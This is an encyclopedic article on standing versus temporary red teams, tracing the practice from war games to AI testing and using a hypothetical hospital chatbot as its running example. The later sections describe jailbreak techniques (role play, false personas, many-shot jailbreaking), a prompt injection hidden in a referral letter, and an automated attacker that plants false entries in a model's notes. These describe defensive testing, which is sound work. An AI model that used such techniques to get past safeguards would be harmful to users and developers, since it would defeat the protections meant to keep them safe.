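# Standing red teams and temporary red-team exercises in the testing of AI systems

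## What is a red team, and when is it standing or temporary?

A red team is a group of people who attack or challenge a system or plan on its owner's behalf, so that the owner can fix weaknesses before an enemy, a criminal or an unlucky user finds them. Armies, intelligence agencies and companies use red teams to test war plans, buildings and computer networks. Companies that build AI models now also use them to provoke a model into giving dangerous, false or abusive answers, and then change the model or the software around it.

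A standing red team is one that an organisation keeps permanently, with its own staff and a mandate covering many systems. An organisation can also run a red-team exercise, bringing people together to investigate a single question and disbanding them once they have reported. In either case, the sponsor is the person or body that commissions the work, sets the question and receives the findings.

Definitions of a red team differ mainly in how much they count as an attack. The *red team* entry in the computer-security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers only authorised groups that emulate an adversary's attack on an organisation's security. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) has a wider definition, under which the target can be an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas or assumptions, and nobody needs to break into anything.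 *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, also has a wide definition, in which the distinguishing feature is that an enterprise deliberately sets up a group to dispute its own thinking. The wide definition suits AI better, because a chatbot can do harm without an attacker.

### From war games to chatbots

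There are two explanations for the "red" in "red team". *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the Cold War, when the US military had some of its own people play the enemy in war games and the presumed enemy was the Soviet Union. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red ones for their opponents. Both may be right, since the colours could come from the Prussian game and the term "red team" from the US military. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military used "red team" as a formal term as early as the 1960s and called its own side the blue team.

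The practice then moved to computers. Majumdar and colleagues write that the US National Security Agency pioneered it in the 1980s, when independent evaluators simulated attacks on classified systems. In the 1990s, companies hired "tiger teams" to do similar work.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early call to extend red-teaming to AI, still used the term in its security sense, in which experts plan and carry out attacks on an organisation's systems and practices. Generative AI changed the meaning. Testers of a language model mostly type, and they succeed when the model produces something that its developer wanted to prevent. In 2023 more than 2,000 volunteers did this at DEF CON, a hacking conference. That October, President Biden's executive order on AI defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". The US government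 has since rescinded the order, but the term is still vague. At a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, participants generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, though some researchers dispute even that.

Majumdar and colleagues object that red-teaming, as applied to AI, has narrowed from a critical-thinking exercise to a search for flaws in a single model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming and argues that AI red teams should also examine the parts of a product that contain no AI. The two papers disagree about what red-teaming fundamentally is, but both argue that testers focus too much on the model and too little on what surrounds it.

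### What a red team is not

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tasks and scoring rule, so the scores are comparable. Red-teamers improvise, trying variants when an attack partly works, so two teams with the same brief will produce different results. CSET notes that a red team can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none. The two methods also inform each other. *What is red teaming?*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how Microsoft used its testers' findings as seeds for larger measurement datasets. Microsoft did not regard the findings themselves as a replacement for measurement at scale.

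Penetration testing is closer to red teaming. Security experts search a computer system for ways in and list what they find. According to Feffer and colleagues, a red team instead starts from an adversary and maps the vulnerabilities that this adversary would see. Defenders usually know that a penetration test is coming, while a red team may arrive unannounced and may trick staff or walk into the building. The Cyber Scheme's *Red Team Definition*, a set of standard descriptions from a UK industry body, was written because clients kept asking for the wrong service, partly because they believed that red teaming is simply "better".

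An audit compares an organisation's practices with a standard and ends in a verdict, while red-teaming has no such standard and usually no pass mark. Confusing the two can hinder a red team, which depends on what a system's builders are willing to tell it. Feffer and colleagues, citing earlier work by Wood and Duggan, write that people who think they face an audit may share less about possible vulnerabilities.

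A red cell plays a particular adversary. The UK Ministry of Defence uses the term for a team that adopts the viewpoint, or even the persona, of an opponent or key stakeholder and works out how that party would react. Usage varies. The Defense Science Board counts surrogate adversaries as one type of red team, and NIST's definition of a red team is close to that of a red cell. The distinction is still worth keeping for AI. A red cell might play a ransomware gang for a month. A red team can do that too, and can also test how a system responds to users who mean no harm, such as an exhausted parent who types a muddled question.

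### Standing or temporary is one choice of four

"Standing" describes how long a team lasts, not who its members are, what they may look at or what happens to their findings. According to the Defense Science Board, people can serve briefly on a team that continues for years. Its report describes a standing US missile-defence programme that had run for over ten years and completed more than a dozen missions, each with a new temporary team of about half a dozen young officers and government civilians. The teams had no classified information about the American system and had to design, and often build, ways to defeat it using commercial parts.

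Both standing and temporary red teams can draw their members from inside or outside the organisation. Resident evaluators fall between the two, as they are outsiders who work within a developer and have almost the same access as its employees.

The sponsor also decides how broad the red team's task is. When Microsoft staff first probed OpenAI's GPT-4, they were asked to find as many risks and failure modes as possible. Anthropic set a much narrower task in 2023, when it spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts examining whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. Testers may search narrowly even when their task is broad. Feffer and colleagues compared six AI red-teaming cases and found that some testers with little time kept returning to one risk area because it was easy to get harmful answers there.

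A red team may only advise, or it may also have the authority to delay a release. The Defense Science Board favoured an advisory role, writing in a draft memo for the Secretary of Defense: "Red teams are not an oversight function". But advice may have no visible effect. Several of the countermeasures from the missile-defence programme worked in flight tests, yet the Board could not tell whether the programme had much effect on missile defence. By contrast, the US Navy team that searches for weaknesses in its missile submarines reported directly to a senior official who was outside the submarine programme's management and could order corrections. An AI developer could go further and require the red team to confirm repairs before any release. The builders would probably then be less candid, since they would have a reason to hide problems from the red team, as they do from an auditor.

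Four choices with two options each make sixteen possible arrangements. Permanent and temporary teams can each be in-house or hired from outside, and there are real cases of all four combinations. People confuse duration with employment more often than any other pair of choices, assuming that permanent teams are in-house and temporary ones are hired.

| Duration | Members | Case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
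| Standing | Inside | The US Navy's submarine programme, which began in the early 1970s and was still running in 2003 | Defense Science Board |
| Standing | Outside | The Defense Adaptive Red Team, which the Pentagon set up in 2001 to serve military commands | Defense Science Board |
| Temporary | Inside | More than 20 Microsoft specialists who probed GPT-4 before the company built it into a product | Frontier Model Forum |
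| Temporary | Outside | 41 researchers and professionals whom OpenAI recruited to test GPT-4 | Frontier Model Forum |

The Defense Adaptive Red Team was outside the commands it served but belonged to the same department. A security firm on a rolling contract would similarly be an outsider to the company it served. The number of OpenAI's testers is less certain than it appears, since Gillespie and colleagues put it at more than 50.

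### A hospital chatbot, and the words for testing it

Suppose a hospital group is three months from releasing a chatbot that gives patients medical advice. It rents a language model from an AI developer and connects the model to patients' records, the group's leaflets and the appointment calendar. It also adds a rule that any message about chest pain or similar warning signs goes to a nurse. The medical director is the sponsor of any testing.

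The model is the trained program that produces the text. The system is the model together with the records, the leaflets, the calendar, the rule and the nurse. A good model can be part of a bad system. For example, it may calculate a dose correctly from the wrong patient's record. Microsoft tested both. After the open-ended round on GPT-4 itself, more than 50 specialists tested Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to contain the model, in weekly sprints with the protections in place. They had a list of risks from the earlier round and still found new ones.

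Before anyone attacks the chatbot, the sponsor needs a threat model, which states who might cause harm with or through the system, how, and with what result. One threat model for the hospital might describe a patient with no technical skill who persuades the chatbot to recommend a dose above the safe limit. Another might involve no ill will, as when a parent describes a child's meningitis symptoms in poor English and the chatbot recommends rest.

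A safeguard is a measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its output. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model do what its safeguards should prevent. A patient seeking an unsafe dose, for instance, might pose as a pharmacist writing an exam question. A universal jailbreak works across many different requests. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material that the model reads, and the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker, as in a jailbreak. For example, a patient might upload a referral letter that contains a hidden instruction, which the chatbot then follows against the patient's wishes.

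Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. If 12 out of 400 attempts succeed, the rate is 3%. An attacker can improve the odds by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Real attempts are not independent, and the rate also depends on who made them and how hard they tried, so the rate means little without a description of the attacks.

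The developer reports its own tests in a system card, the document that sets out a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. OpenAI summarised the results of its GPT-4 red-team exercise in one. The hospital group should read the card for its rented model, but the card will not cover the group's own leaflets, calendar or nurses.

The medical director could hire a permanent team. Recruitment might use up most of the three months, so the benefit would come mainly after the launch. The team would test each new version of the model, retrying every attack that had worked before, and would test the group's other software between versions. Its members would find out how long the nurse really takes to answer on a Sunday. They would also get to know the chatbot's builders well, which would affect their judgement.

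The director could instead run a four-week exercise on whether the chatbot can talk a patient out of seeking urgent care. An emergency doctor, a pharmacist, an interpreter and a security tester would attack a test copy stocked with invented records, write their report and go back to their jobs. The report would describe the version they tested, which is why CSET calls such results a snapshot. If the developer updated the model two months later, nobody would be on hand to test the new version.

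A public competition would open the test copy to anyone, with prizes for the worst answers. At DEF CON, the organisers lowered the technical barriers enough for novices and even children to take part. A similar crowd would bring the hospital languages, habits and ways of misdescribing a symptom that no panel of experts would think of. However, Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced testers working under time limits typically focused on areas that were easy to attack, which could leave harder risk areas completely untested. The hospital could expect many rude or absurd answers and perhaps none about two drugs that interact badly in a patient with kidney disease. A clinician would then have to sort the entries.

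## Why form a red team for a single task?

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* gives the clearest advice in favour of temporary red teams. It says that an organisation should ideally form a red team for one plan or project, rather than keep "a standing team that addresses a range of different tasks" (third edition, June 2021, paragraph 7.5). This was still the latest edition the ministry listed in April 2026.

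The ministry does not explain the advice. It does not insist on it either, because the handbook is also meant for organisations considering a permanent red team. The 2021 edition offers only limited support for formal red teams of any duration. The previous edition, from 2013, was a guide to using independent red teams. The new one argues that such teams take a long time to form, that organisations often lack the resources for them and that events may move too fast for them. It mainly teaches a "red team mindset", in which people apply quick critical-thinking techniques to their own daily work.

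### Members, size and sponsor

For a formal team, the UK Ministry of Defence recommends mixing highly experienced specialists in the topic with good analytical thinkers who know nothing about it and so see it afresh. For the hospital chatbot, the specialists could be an emergency doctor and a pharmacist, and the other members could include an air-accident investigator with no medical training.

A team can have between two and 20 members, but the ministry considers four to eight best and six ideal. Smaller teams lack variety of thought. Discussion in larger teams becomes slow and hard to lead, and each member contributes less. The ministry gives no source for these numbers and adds that there are no fixed rules.

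The sponsor sets the question, defines the scope and, where necessary, gives the team authority to do the work. The sponsor must also prepare the rest of the organisation for criticism and be ready to act on the findings. Many sponsors do not make the question clear. The members of the Defense Science Board's task force, who had served on red teams, said they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective.

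The ministry also lists the advantages and disadvantages of an external red team. Its members have no investment in the plan, are less prejudiced about it, bring fresh perspectives and may have expertise that the planners lack. But the planners may resent the team, the team may be tactless or seem too inexpert to comment, and an unscrupulous sponsor may use it for "hatchet jobs". Red teams also consume resources and take time to set up. A permanent team can have the same advantages, because "external" here means separate from the planners, not temporary. The set-up time counts against temporary teams, since an organisation that forms a new team for each question has to spend that time again.

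### Reconstructing the argument

Readers therefore have to reconstruct the argument for paragraph 7.5. It probably starts with expertise, because the ministry goes straight from the advice to the choice of members. The same six people cannot be experts on both fuel supply and cyber defence, but a sponsor who picks a new team for each task can match its members to the question.

However, this requires new members, not necessarily a new team. The long-running US missile-defence programme described earlier changed members for every mission. The US Army's Red Franchise, an office founded in 1999 to describe the conditions and enemies the army might face, was also a lasting organisation and made heavy use of outside experts, according to the Defense Science Board. Newcomers also lack knowledge of the organisation. Micah Zenko, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, studied red teams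 in the armed forces, intelligence agencies and business for his book *Red Team*. According to Jason Begley's (2016) review, Zenko concluded that red-teamers should come from outside but know the organisation and have empathy for it. People who arrive for four weeks may not have time to get to know it.

Single-task teams may also be more impartial, because they have no earlier findings to defend. A permanent team that approved a system last year would be embarrassed to find an old flaw in it this year. But temporary members can have other loyalties. The Defense Science Board describes the awkward position of an engineer on a red team who has to challenge the Chief Engineer, for whom he has worked and will work again. A permanent red-teamer does not have to return to such a boss. Outsiders don't either, but they may want the next contract. Permanent teams also have the advantage of remembering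 their earlier findings, so they can check whether anybody fixed the flaws.

A red team that soon disbands should be at less risk of capture, the gradual loss of its independence to the organisation it is meant to challenge. The Board names capture among the typical causes of failure, but adds that a red team can capture itself by trying to work out what the sponsor really wants, which can happen on the first day. A sponsor who assembles a team for one question can also choose people whose answer is predictable. Temporary teams can still do poor work. Zenko's examples include the CIA's "B Team" of 1976, a temporary group whose assessment of the Soviet nuclear arsenal Begley calls corrupted.

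Cost is probably another reason, since a temporary team needs no permanent budget. It also leaves people alone for the rest of the year, which fits Zenko's advice to red-team just enough and no more, because the process is stressful and can become disruptive. But it exists only when somebody asks for it, while a permanent team can start work before a manager becomes worried. The Defense Science Board complains that organisations too often call for red teams after major problems have arisen, when changing direction is more painful.

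The Board's examples include two single-task teams that succeeded. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how to answer a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, Ted Sorensen and others wanted to ignore it and reply to an earlier letter. The president sent Robert Kennedy and Sorensen into another room to draft that reply. He compared their draft with the State Department's and signed the one they had written. The team had a single question, and its sponsor could act on the answer immediately.

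The other example is a commission on the threat from ballistic missiles, which Congress created and Donald Rumsfeld chaired. In 1998 the commission examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions. According to the Defense Science Board, the commission may have affected the management of the missile-defence programme more than any other external red team. The long-running programme of young officers had no such visible effect. The comparison favours the temporary team, but its mandate from Congress and its prominent chairman may have mattered more than its duration. The Board was also not a neutral judge, because it advises the Secretary of Defense, and Rumsfeld held that post when it published this assessment in 2003.

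### Organisations that keep a permanent team

The ministry objects to a standing team that takes on a range of tasks. The US Navy's submarine security programme was permanent but had only one subject, the ways an enemy could threaten US ballistic-missile submarines, so its members could be experts. It first looked for weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit. In the mid-1980s it turned to assessing the intelligence agencies' findings, and it later covered terrorism and the security of submarines in port. The standard for success also changed. During the Cold War a submarine had to survive for hours, long enough to deter a nuclear exchange, while afterwards the Navy measured survival in days or months.

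The Defense Science Board says the programme has lasted partly because it had stable funding, highly competent people, freedom to criticise and access to the details of the submarine programme. A team formed for one report in 1975 might have done equally good work, but it would not have been there to notice that the threat had changed.

Companies that defend computer networks have a further reason to keep a permanent team, because real attackers do not announce themselves and their methods change. Miessler (2016), in *Five Attributes of an Effective Corporate Red Team*, argues that a company's red team should attack it constantly, in campaigns lasting weeks or months, so that staff know an attack could come on any day. He also argues that the team should keep copying the techniques of current criminals and measure whether breaking in is getting harder. A single exercise cannot show that trend.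 Miessler drew his list from conversations with colleagues at the security firm IOActive and with the heads of leading red teams, and he offers no data comparing continuous with occasional testing.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a permanent red team that imitated terrorists attacking airports. The agency set it up after the bombing of Pan Am flight 103, when a presidential commission told it in 1990 to improve its security testing. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the team's former leaders, described its results to the commission investigating the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic* (2003), he says that the team sent 31 simulated bombs through checked baggage at a major European airport in 1996, and all 31 got onto US aircraft. In 1998 it beat the access controls at a major American airport about 85% of the time. Where the FAA's own field offices reported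 that an airport detected 90% of test objects, the red team would find a rate of about 10%. Dzakovic says that the FAA did not fix the problems at the European and American airports and that the team never went back to either.

The results also depended on surprise. In 1999, Dzakovic's manager ordered the team to notify the local FAA office a couple of days before each test. The next two airports had a success rate of 100%. Dzakovic then stopped giving notice, and success rates returned to their usual low level. Two airports are a small sample, but the pattern supports Miessler's view that staff should not know when an attack is coming.

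Dzakovic accused FAA managers of deliberately ignoring and suppressing the team's warnings. The Transportation Department's Inspector General investigated, and the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, sent the findings to the president. The Inspector General confirmed that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team, creating a substantial and specific danger to public safety, but did not find that managers had deliberately covered up or suppressed its results. According to Begley, Zenko goes much further and links the neglect of warnings about Boston's Logan airport to the success of the 11 September attacks.

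The FAA team was permanent, yet its managers did not act on its warnings and had years to restrict its tests. Sponsors can treat a temporary team just as badly. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise, the side playing the enemy won decisively on the first day, and Begley describes the reaction as organisational denial. The Defense Science Board concluded that the organisers had orchestrated events in a way that prevented free play, which made the exercise more a demonstration than an experiment.

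A permanent team may also lack a clear job. In 2010 the head of the US Marine Corps ordered red teams for the staffs of its expeditionary forces and brigades. Rega (2013), in *MEB and MEB Red Teams; Required Conditions and Placement Options*, found that these teams had no doctrine or accepted standards, and that the resulting confusion made them less effective. Rega, a Marine major, had been a red-teamer for three years and had learned the work by trial and error. He advised red-teamers to build personal relationships with the rest of the staff as early as possible, which is easier for a permanent team. A team formed for a single task ought to have a clear job, but the experience of the Defense Science Board's members suggests that it often doesn't.

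### A permanent office for temporary exercises

The UK Ministry of Defence has combined a standing team with temporary exercises. Its Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which advises the Defence Secretary, had a core team of about 25 people in 2023, according to the UK Civil Service's *Skills* (2023). Over two and a half years, it ran almost 40 formal red-team exercises and dozens of informal ones. The core team could draw on experts from inside and outside the ministry, and it often worked with partners, including the think tank that wrote the handbook. It ran some exercises quickly to support decisions on subjects such as Ukraine.

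With this arrangement, the experts can change with the question, while the core staff already know the ministry and how to run an exercise, which saves much of the set-up time. However, the ministry has to pay permanent staff, who are still exposed to capture because they serve the same department after each report. The office's performance is also hard to judge. The UK Civil Service counts the exercises and admits that challenge is "not always successful", but it does not name a decision that any of them changed.

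### Appointed and sincere dissenters

The Yom Kippur War took Israel's military intelligence by surprise in 1973. After an official inquiry, the service set up a permanent Devil's Advocate Unit to question the assumptions of its Research Department and examine unlikely scenarios. The unit's head, a colonel, reports to the chief of military intelligence and not to the head of the Research Department.

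Such a unit can raise a question that no sponsor has asked. *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* (Times of Israel, 2024) relays a television report that the unit's head gave four warnings in the three weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. He wrote twice to all senior military and political decision-makers, challenging the prevailing assessment. A temporary team would have existed only if one of them had already doubted that assessment. The attack still came as a surprise, perhaps partly because people expect a devil's advocate to disagree. In 2008 the unit's head at the time said its contrary view had turned out to be right in few cases, which gives a general who knows this some reason to discount the next warning.

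Psychologists have tested whether an appointed dissenter is as useful as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment, in which each participant considered a compensation case with what she believed were three other people, though the researchers had written their arguments in advance. On the first ballot, she learned that two of the others also favoured low compensation. The third either agreed or argued for high compensation. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the dissenter's arguments were the same in both cases. Afterwards, each participant listed her thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and separated her own ideas from paraphrases of what others had said.

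Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that an earlier comparison of devil's advocates with sincere dissenters found that a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. In their own experiment, they measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed. They also varied whether people knew the devil's advocate's real opinion and whether it matched or contradicted the assigned position. The sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate, even the one whom people knew to believe the argument. Varol (2018), summarising the research, writes that groups with an appointed devil's advocate showed hardly more original thinking than groups with no dissenter.

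In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere dissenter makes others think again, even when the dissenter is wrong.

Other research is more favourable to the appointed role. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectic inquiry, which means debating a plan and a counter-plan based on opposing assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions. The study did not compare either method with sincere dissent, so it does not contradict Nemeth and colleagues.

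None of these experiments tested how long a red team should last, but they suggest that a sponsor should look for people who really disagree. This is easier when choosing a team for one question. President Kennedy did this in 1962 when he asked for another draft from his brother and Sorensen, who had already objected to the State Department's approach. Members of a permanent team have to challenge whatever plan comes next, including plans they think are good, so they are closer to appointed devil's advocates. Zenko counts the ad hoc devil's advocate among the worst practices in red teaming. The UK Ministry of Defence still recommends the technique but advises rotating the role. It also warns that if nobody takes the objections seriously, people may become more confident in a plan because it seems to have passed a test.

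### Criticising a plan and attacking a system

A red team's sincerity matters much less when it can demonstrate a flaw. The 31 fake bombs got onto the aircraft whatever the testers believed about the airport. Someone who criticises a plan usually can't show anything so concrete and has to persuade people. Paragraph 7.5 belongs to a chapter about criticising plans, and the ministry would call a team that plays an adversary a red cell, not a red team. Much AI testing consists of imitating attackers, so the paragraph's advice does not automatically apply to it.

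Criticism of a plan is most useful before the sponsor commits to it, and a team can often disband after that. But an AI system needs testing again after each update, and attackers may invent new jailbreaks between updates.

The hospital group's medical director faces both kinds of problem. Within a week, and before the hospital's board votes, six well-chosen people could criticise the plan to replace the evening telephone line with the chatbot. Testers would have to attack the chatbot repeatedly to find out whether an instruction hidden in a referral letter can take control of it.

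## How is a temporary red-team exercise on an AI model run?

Attacking the model is a fairly small part of a red-team exercise on AI. In a worked example from *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator, the attacks take less than 40% of the staff time. The paper divides an exercise into four phases, in which the organisation assembles a team and sets objectives, the team attacks the model, the team analyses the results, and the organisation acts on them.

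*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI works with outside testers. The company calls an exercise a campaign, meaning a limited effort to test one model, system or issue. A campaign has four steps: choosing the testers, choosing which versions of the model they get, preparing their instructions and tools, and turning the results into evaluations. The first three come before any attack. Unlike Ofcom, OpenAI does not treat repairing the model as a separate step, though it does make repairs. The hospital group could use both accounts to plan its four-week exercise testing whether the chatbot can talk a patient out of seeking urgent care.

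### From a threat model to a question

OpenAI begins with a threat model for each area of testing, based on early test results, problems with previous models and how its staff expect people to use the new one. Staff then write a few questions for each area. In medicine, the sample questions include whether a model has become more overconfident and whether it invents more citations.

The developer's staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early results, so the exercise starts with the problems they already suspect. Outside testers can add to the list if the sponsor lets them.

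A red team's question can be open-ended or targeted. OpenAI asked outside testers of its o1 models to try jailbreaks and requests for help with planning attacks, and to examine the models' use in the natural sciences and in AI research, according to its paper *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). In Ofcom's much narrower worked example, the question is whether a new chatbot on a fictional social media service, used mostly by children, will produce content about eating disorders. The team agrees on a definition, collects examples of what does and doesn't meet it, and asks the model's developer which weaknesses it has already found. The team then invents personas, including a child who comes across the material by accident and one with an eating disorder who searches for it.

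Ofcom's scenarios cover ordinary use as well as deliberate misuse and attempts to get past filters. For ordinary use, Ofcom gives the example of Google's AI search feature, which told people that eating rocks could be healthy.

The most common mistake at this stage is probably leaving the harm undefined. Ofcom cites the advocacy group Data & Society, which argues that red-teaming works best when nobody disputes what counts as a flaw. The hospital's medical director would have to decide in advance whether "see how you feel in the morning" counts as discouraging urgent care. Ofcom also recommends setting a threshold above which the organisation will treat the model as unsafe. Without one, a sponsor eager to launch can decide afterwards that almost any result is acceptable.

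### Recruiting the testers

The question an exercise is meant to answer determines whom to recruit. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk of a model acting autonomously or seeking power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it was more interested in people who understood misinformation and bias. Ofcom suggests combining specialists in the harm being tested for with general software testers and engineers who can automate some of the work.

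The testers' language skills and local knowledge also matter. ActiveFence, a company that tests AI models for safety, had experts write more than 20,000 prompts in seven languages. Its Bengali hate-speech prompts included anti-Hindu phrases used by Bangladeshi Muslim nationalists, which a team translating English insults would probably have missed.

Testers don't always need to know much about AI. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, worked with the security firm HackerOne and paid hackers for each flaw they found in its AI features. Snap gave them about a hundred descriptions of forbidden images to try to generate. A member of Snap's safety team was surprised that many hackers who knew little about AI still got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

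Organisations tend to recruit the people who are easiest to find. Anthropic acknowledges in *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) that most of its red-teaming took place in English and from a US perspective. Testers can also have their own interests. Ahmad and colleagues point out that many do research or run businesses, and that seeing a model months before their competitors gives them an unfair advantage.

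### Choosing what they attack

Depending on what it wants to learn, a developer can give testers an early model without safeguards, a version with some or all of them, or the product that the public already uses. Testing the early model shows what it can do without safeguards, which helps the developer decide how much protection it needs. But Ahmad and colleagues warn that an early model is often awkward to use, so testers may underestimate what the final version can do. Their findings may also be out of date by the time they are reported.

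A nearly finished version is better for finding gaps in the safeguards, although it may lack the monitoring and enforcement that protect the released product. Testing the released product gives the most realistic results, but by then users may already have run into the flaws. Anthropic chooses the version according to the threat model, giving some testers the ordinary version of its model Claude and others a non-commercial version with different safeguards.

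The hospital would do better with two test copies of the chatbot than with one. Testers would switch off the rule that sends urgent messages to a nurse in the first copy, to find out how often the chatbot itself gives dangerous reassurance. They would leave the rule on in the second, to find out how many of the patients at risk of that reassurance still reach a nurse. If they had only the second copy, they could miss the chatbot's dangerous answers until somebody changed the rule.

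The results are harder to analyse when developers supply models with different levels of protection. According to the organisers' report, which OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces in part, this was a problem at the DEF CON event in 2023, where some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection. A high success rate against one model could mean that it was worse, or only that its developer had supplied it without its usual protection.

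### Instructions, tools and records

Testers need to know what the model can do, what safeguards it has, which risks to focus on and how to report what they find. OpenAI gives them looser instructions when it wants to find new risks and more detailed ones when it wants to test a known threat. Detailed instructions make results easier to compare, but testers who follow them closely are less likely to find anything the sponsor had not thought of.

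The tool testers use to reach the model also affects what they find. A programming interface lets a technical tester send thousands of prompts automatically. The chat window is slower but closer to what users will see, so the hospital should use it for at least some of the testing. OpenAI has also used a platform that displays several answers to the same prompt side by side, which helps because a model can give a safe answer once and a dangerous one the next time.

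OpenAI usually asks testers to record the full prompt and answer, the type of harm, its severity and their reasons for that rating. An engineer who couldn't reproduce the conversation could do little with a note that "the chatbot was dismissive about chest pain". Even a full transcript may not be enough when a model uses other software. If the hospital chatbot books a routine appointment for someone who needs an ambulance, the record should also include what the calendar showed and how the chatbot used it.

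### Attacking the model

The testers try to make the model fail. They may ask it to play a character, tell it not to refuse, bury a request in irrelevant material or interrupt one task with another. Ofcom says that models which resist a single technique often fail when testers combine several. In a newer technique called many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which an AI assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a real harmful question. Anthropic found that this worked better once the number of invented conversations passed a certain point.

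Human testers can change direction based on what they find. If a request written as a story works, they can spend the afternoon trying other stories. Software can try many more variations, and OpenAI now uses AI to attack its own models. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained by having it attack other models while those models were trained to resist. The attacking model focused on prompt injection. According to OpenAI, it found a new attack that inserts a false entry into another model's working notes, so that the other model treats a claim as already checked.

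In 2024 OpenAI described automated attackers as either repeating known strategies or inventing new ones that didn't work. Its account of GPT-Red suggests this has changed, though the evidence comes from OpenAI, which built it. The company's researchers say the risks grow as models begin to use files, websites and other programs, and *MIT Technology Review* reports that human teams struggle to keep up by themselves.

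Human testers are often short of time. A red-teaming expert told Ofcom that criminals may spend hours on a single conversation, which a team with many harms to test often cannot do. One of Ofcom's interviewees said that testers often reach a saturation point after 20 hours of reviewing content. The material can also distress testers. Snap and HackerOne blurred harmful images until a tester chose to look, and Anthropic set up online spaces where its testers could talk to one another.

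Some tests are illegal. In the UK, it is a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse material, even for a test. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, suggests checking separately whether a model can produce pornography and whether it can depict children. A model that can do both can probably combine them.

### Judging and grouping the findings

After the attacks, the sponsor has to decide which of the resulting conversations matter. OpenAI's staff compare each example with the company's policies. If no policy covers it, they may write a new one or change how they want the model to behave. Testers of GPT-4o's voice feature, for example, found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice by accident. This raised the risk of fraud, and it was also a fault because the model was supposed to keep to a preset voice.

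Testers and developers may disagree about what counts as harm. A red team can't defend its view after it disbands, so it helps to record why each severity rating was given.

Ofcom recommends calculating the attack success rate separately for each harm and technique, which helps engineers decide what to fix first. In its fictional example, the chatbot is weaker on images than on text and especially vulnerable to role play.

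Counting only safe and unsafe answers can mislead. ActiveFence has used a five-point scale that separates refusals from irrelevant answers and from failures to understand the request. None of these does immediate harm, but only a refusal shows that the model detected the danger. If a model failed to understand a harmful request, a more capable version might comply with it.

Many teams use automated classifiers to sort the answers, and these make mistakes. A developer told Ofcom about one that classed belly buttons as sexual content. In a separate Ofcom study, a popular tool misclassified 87% of the genuine examples of hate speech in a test set. Human judging gets harder as models produce more advanced scientific answers, because fewer people know enough to tell whether an answer is dangerous.

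### Fixing and testing again

Developers can retrain the model, add filters to its input or output, or restrict its release. Early testers of DALL-E found that its filters on sexual images missed "visual synonyms", which are descriptions of permitted things that look like forbidden ones, so OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. OpenAI also limited the release of Voice Engine, which generates synthetic speech, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse.

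Experts told Ofcom that firms sometimes skip repairs because they are eager to launch. Firms are also less likely to fix a flaw that appears only after, say, more than 20 exchanges, because ordinary users rarely talk to a model for that long. Ignoring such flaws would be a mistake for the hospital, because a worried patient might talk to the model for hours.

Repairs may not work. Ofcom cites a 2023 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. OpenAI and Google had reportedly strengthened their chatbots' safeguards, but five months later NewsGuard found that the chatbots still produced false narratives to the same degree. A sponsor therefore has to repeat the original attacks on the repaired system and then try new ones. It should also check that the repair hasn't caused other harm. For example, a filter that blocked all talk of overdoses would stop a patient from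 learning that she had taken too many tablets.

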